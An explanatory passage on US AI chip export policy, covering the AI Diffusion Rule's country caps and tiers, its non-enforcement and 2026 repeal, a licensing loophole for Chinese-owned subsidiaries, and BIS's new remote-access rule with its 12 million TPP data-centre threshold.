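China still seems to be short of chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing power of the largest American one. Yet Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, a newsletter relaying a Reuters report, wrote that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. If China's government will leave domestic demand unmet to help its own chip industry, it might also export some chips before meeting that demand.

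CSIS was more concerned about a slower change, in which Tier 2 countries might cooperate on simpler chips of their own or build on freely available Chinese models that need less computing power. Brookings likewise expected Brazil, India, Israel and the UAE to look for suppliers outside American control. Nobody can test these forecasts, because buyers never faced the caps. CSIS also thought the Trump administration would more likely than not keep and expand the rule, which proved wrong within months.

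### Equal caps and divided allies

India has about a thousand times as many people as Estonia, but BIS gave both the same cap. The 17 EU members in Tier 2 could together have licensed about 848,000 H100s, 17 times as many as India. BIS's concern with large clusters is a partial defence of equal caps, because a cluster of 50,000 H100s can train the same model in either country, and a cap based on population would have let India build much larger clusters. Still, India's universities, banks and hospitals would have had to share an allowance that Estonia would have struggled to use, and Brookings pointed out that such buyers use advanced chips for much besides AI.

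The tiers also offended allies. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were in Tier 2 (the Carnegie Endowment put the number at almost two dozen), including Poland and the Baltic states, which had strongly supported American security policy after Russia invaded Ukraine. On the day BIS released the rule, the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected in a joint statement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

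CSIS inferred that the US had considered how well each country enforced its export controls as well as how loyal it was. IAPS defended that principle, recommending strict import limits even for allies that failed to uphold American controls. The argument is weaker within the EU, where goods cross borders without customs checks. A smuggler exporting chips through Poland could have bought them in Germany, which had no cap, and driven them across the border. Poland's cap would have restricted only buyers who wanted to use the chips in Poland.

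## How was the rule withdrawn, and what is TPP used for now?

BIS announced in a May 2025 press release that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but most of the rule stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026. When BIS repealed the country caps, it began using TPP to measure how much computing power data centres abroad provide to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries.

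### Two days before the deadline

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the head of BIS, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffery Kessler, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS's press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), says the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS did not dispute that chips were leaking to China, and on the same day it published warning signs to help exporters recognise buyers who might pass chips on.

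BIS issued the press release in two versions. In the first, it wrote that the Commerce Department had "initiated" a rescission, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). By 16 May, BIS had replaced it with a version, still dated 13 May, in which the department had "announced" one. "Initiated" was more accurate because a US agency normally changes a regulation by publishing an amendment in the *Federal Register*, which BIS had not done. "Announced" sounds more final, but in the new version BIS still promised a later regulation "formalizing the rescission".

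When an agency stops enforcing a rule, the legal duty remains, and the agency is only promising not to act against people who ignore it. An exporter who sent 10,000 H100s to a Polish company in early 2026 without a licence was breaking the regulation as written, and was relying on BIS not to resume enforcement, which it could have done with another announcement. On 26 August 2026, CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations still contained the conditions for UVEUs, including a requirement to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries.

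BIS also promised a replacement rule but gave no timetable or indication of its contents, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025). By July, the news site Semafor was reporting in *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* that there might not be a replacement.

In March 2026, a Commerce Department draft emerged that looked much like the old rule. It would require companies to get US permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026), which added that the department might change the draft substantially or shelve it. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026) called the draft "diffusion 2.0".

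The Commerce Department said it would not bring the AI Diffusion Rule back. It described internal discussions about "formalizing" the approach from its agreements with Middle Eastern governments. Axios reported that President Trump saw chip exports as leverage in talks with individual countries. Publishing the same cap for every country would have left less to negotiate.

### Did Chinese-owned companies abroad still need a licence?

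The most serious uncertainty was whether BIS would still enforce a licence requirement older than the AI Diffusion Rule. Since November 2023, BIS had required a licence under § 744.23 of the regulations, which covers particular uses and users, to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the company operated. In January 2025 BIS moved the part about the fastest chips into § 742.6, where it became part of the new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later, BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

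Exporters could argue that they were free to sell to, say, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia without a licence, because Section 744.23 no longer covered the fastest chips and Section 742.6 covered them only as part of a worldwide requirement that BIS was not enforcing. Before 2025, sending chips to Malaysia had not in itself required a licence.

An anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened", dated 29 May 2026, set out this reasoning and circulated in Washington. Two days later, BIS published *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It said exporters still needed a licence to supply these customers, because the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule and BIS had stopped enforcing only the rule's "new compliance requirements".

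The 2025 press release was less precise. It reported an instruction not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule but mentioned no exception for older requirements that the rule had moved. The guidance also placed the surviving requirement in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), the same paragraph as the worldwide requirement. BIS was therefore enforcing that paragraph against some buyers and not others, although its text did not distinguish between them.

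Exporters who had relied on the gap now faced the possibility that their past sales were violations. The law firm Crowell, in CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), advised companies to trace their customers' ultimate owners and to consider whether they could voluntarily disclose any violations. BIS did, however, allow genuine data centre operators who otherwise followed the regulations to keep using and servicing chips already in place "until further notice".

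The number of chips that went through the gap is unclear. Only one unnamed chip industry source estimated it, at hundreds of thousands, according to the Reuters report in Aaj TV's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026). If that meant 200,000 of Nvidia's B200s, their combined TPP would have been about nine times a country's old three-year cap. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought that Chinese companies had bought the chips "very likely at scale", but he gave no count.

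Nvidia said that the guidance changed nothing for it, because the Commerce Department had already sent it a letter imposing a separate licence requirement. But the memo's argument applied to the companies that assemble Nvidia's and AMD's chips into servers, as a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore explained. Most buyers get their chips in these servers. Nvidia's spokesperson replied that these partners had always operated as though there were no loophole.

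There is better evidence that the policy was unclear. Trump administration officials spent the following week arguing about what their policy had been for the past year, according to Bloomberg's story in Profit, *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* (2026). On 2 June, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim accused the administration of letting the most advanced chips reach Chinese companies through outdated export rules, according to The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*.

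### What BIS removed and what it kept

BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule through an interim final rule released in mid-November 2026. The interim rule took effect on 19 November, when the *Federal Register* published it (91 FR 74970). In its announcement, BIS (2026) credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it. The rule's text, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI throughout, following an executive order.

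BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement and its country allocations. According to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter (Gayed, 2026), BIS also deleted the LPP exception, the exemption for Tier 1 companies, the data centre VEU scheme with its national and universal approvals, and the control on model weights. Destination-based licensing again applies to the country groups it covered before 2025, with five additions. Buyers in Poland no longer have even a formal cap, while buyers in the United Arab Emirates have lost the exemption for small orders.

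Two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule survived, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One is the exception for companies that manufacture chips and the computers containing them. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, which gives BIS its authority over foreign-made chips.

The five additions are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. All five were in Tier 2. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips there, unless the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files the required reports. Monthly reporting began on 1 December 2026, according to Gayed.

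The exclusion for American companies has no equivalent of the old 7% limit on UVEUs, so an investment like Oracle's in Malaysia would no longer face such a limit. A Japanese company building there would need a licence. Under the old rule, it could have applied for UVEU status too, because Japan was among the 19 Tier 1 countries whose companies the rule favoured.

The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warned that governments that tolerate evasion of the rule could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system. The new rule relies more on penalties than the AI Diffusion Rule did, which let a government earn a larger allocation by cooperating.

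### Why renting had been outside the controls

BIS had long treated renting computing power differently from selling a chip. In a 2009 advisory opinion, it concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Beijing that rented an H100 in Malaysia received the results of calculations, but no chip, software or technology entered China.

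In May 2025, alongside its announcement on the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS warned that exporters might need a licence to supply chips to someone training AI models for companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau. The warning applied only if the exporter knew that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Most customers could still rent chips for commercial models.

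The new § 744.24 covers commercial models as well. BIS still does not treat the rental itself as an export, but it requires a licence to send the chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the exporter knows the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from Macau or D:5 countries. BIS decides these applications case by case.

BIS also requires a licence when a chip's use changes. Otherwise, a data centre could buy chips for German customers and rent them to Chinese ones a month later. Under BIS regulations, a change in a chip's use or user counts as a transfer within a country, so the operator may need a licence even if the chip doesn't move. This applies even to an operator who had no part in the original purchase.

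Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users, are exempt. BIS thinks they do not pose the same security threat as advanced AI models. But customers can use the same chips to train a language model, so a data centre operator relying on the exemption would need a way to know what its customers were running.

### Counting 12 million TPP

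BIS defines a significant amount as more than 12 million aggregate TPP. An H100 scores 15,832 TPP, so a data centre crosses this threshold with its 758th H100. The threshold is about a sixty-sixth of the old country cap and less than half of what one buyer could have bought each year under LPP. A data centre needs far fewer GB300s, a newer chip, to cross it. Each scores 60,000 TPP, so 200 of them total exactly 12 million and the 201st exceeds the threshold.

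BIS adds together the TPP of "linked data centers", so an operator cannot stay below the threshold simply by spreading a customer's chips over several linked buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. For example, an operator might provide a Chinese customer with 300 H100s at each of three sites. Each site would provide 4.75 million TPP, well below the threshold, but if the sites are linked, the total is 14.25 million and the licence requirement applies.

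Unlike the old country total, the new count partly reflects whether chips can work together, although its definition of linked sites seems to cover more than training clusters. Cloud companies often balance work and copy data between distant sites for reliability, even when the connections are too slow to train one large model across them. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to D:5 and Macau customers from the rest. It also lists the threshold and the method of adding sites together as issues for industry to raise with BIS.

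Descriptions of the rule also leave it unclear whether the sum is for each customer or for all customers together. BIS's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity" from one of these countries, whereas Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If an operator rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, neither customer exceeds 12 million TPP, but together they have 12.67 million.

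The two limits use the same unit to count different things:

| | Country allocation, 2025 | Data centre threshold, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What BIS counts | TPP of chips licensed to a country | TPP that a data centre provides to D:5 and Macau companies |
| Where it applies | Tier 2 countries | Data centres anywhere abroad |
| Limit | 790 million for 2025 to 2027 | 12 million at one data centre or across linked ones |
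| H100-equivalents | 49,900 | 758 |
| Above the limit | Policy of denial | Licence required, with case-by-case review |

In Norland, the invented Tier 2 country, one company had a licence for 30,000 H100s. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, these used 60% of Norland's allocation, whether the company rented them to Norwegian hospitals or to Chinese AI developers. Under the new rule, none of them count towards the threshold if the hospitals rent them all. If a Chinese developer rents 800 of them, the data centre is providing 12.67 million TPP, which exceeds the threshold. As BIS words the requirement, exporters would then need a licence to send any further advanced chips to that data centre, including chips for the hospitals.

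BIS could have tracked the old total using its own licensing records, but the new one depends on what operators know about their customers. An operator has to find out who ultimately owns each customer, and perhaps whether that customer is renting for someone else, since the rule also covers indirect access. The exporter also needs to know enough about the data centre's business to tell whether a licence is necessary. Adding up the chips' TPP is easy, but a front company can hide which chips should be counted.

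TPP measures speed and doesn't account for how long a customer has the chips. Renting 758 H100s comes to 12 million TPP whether the rental lasts an afternoon or a year, although the customer who rents for a year can do thousands of times as many calculations. For training a model, the length of the rental matters as much as the number of chips.

BIS still uses TPP to classify individual chips under 3A090. Since January 2026, it has also used TPP to decide which chips for China qualify for case-by-case review.

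Data centres that were already providing more than the threshold before 19 November 2026 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions". Whether they obtain it in time depends partly on how quickly BIS processes applications. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements open to challenge. BIS is accepting comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027.
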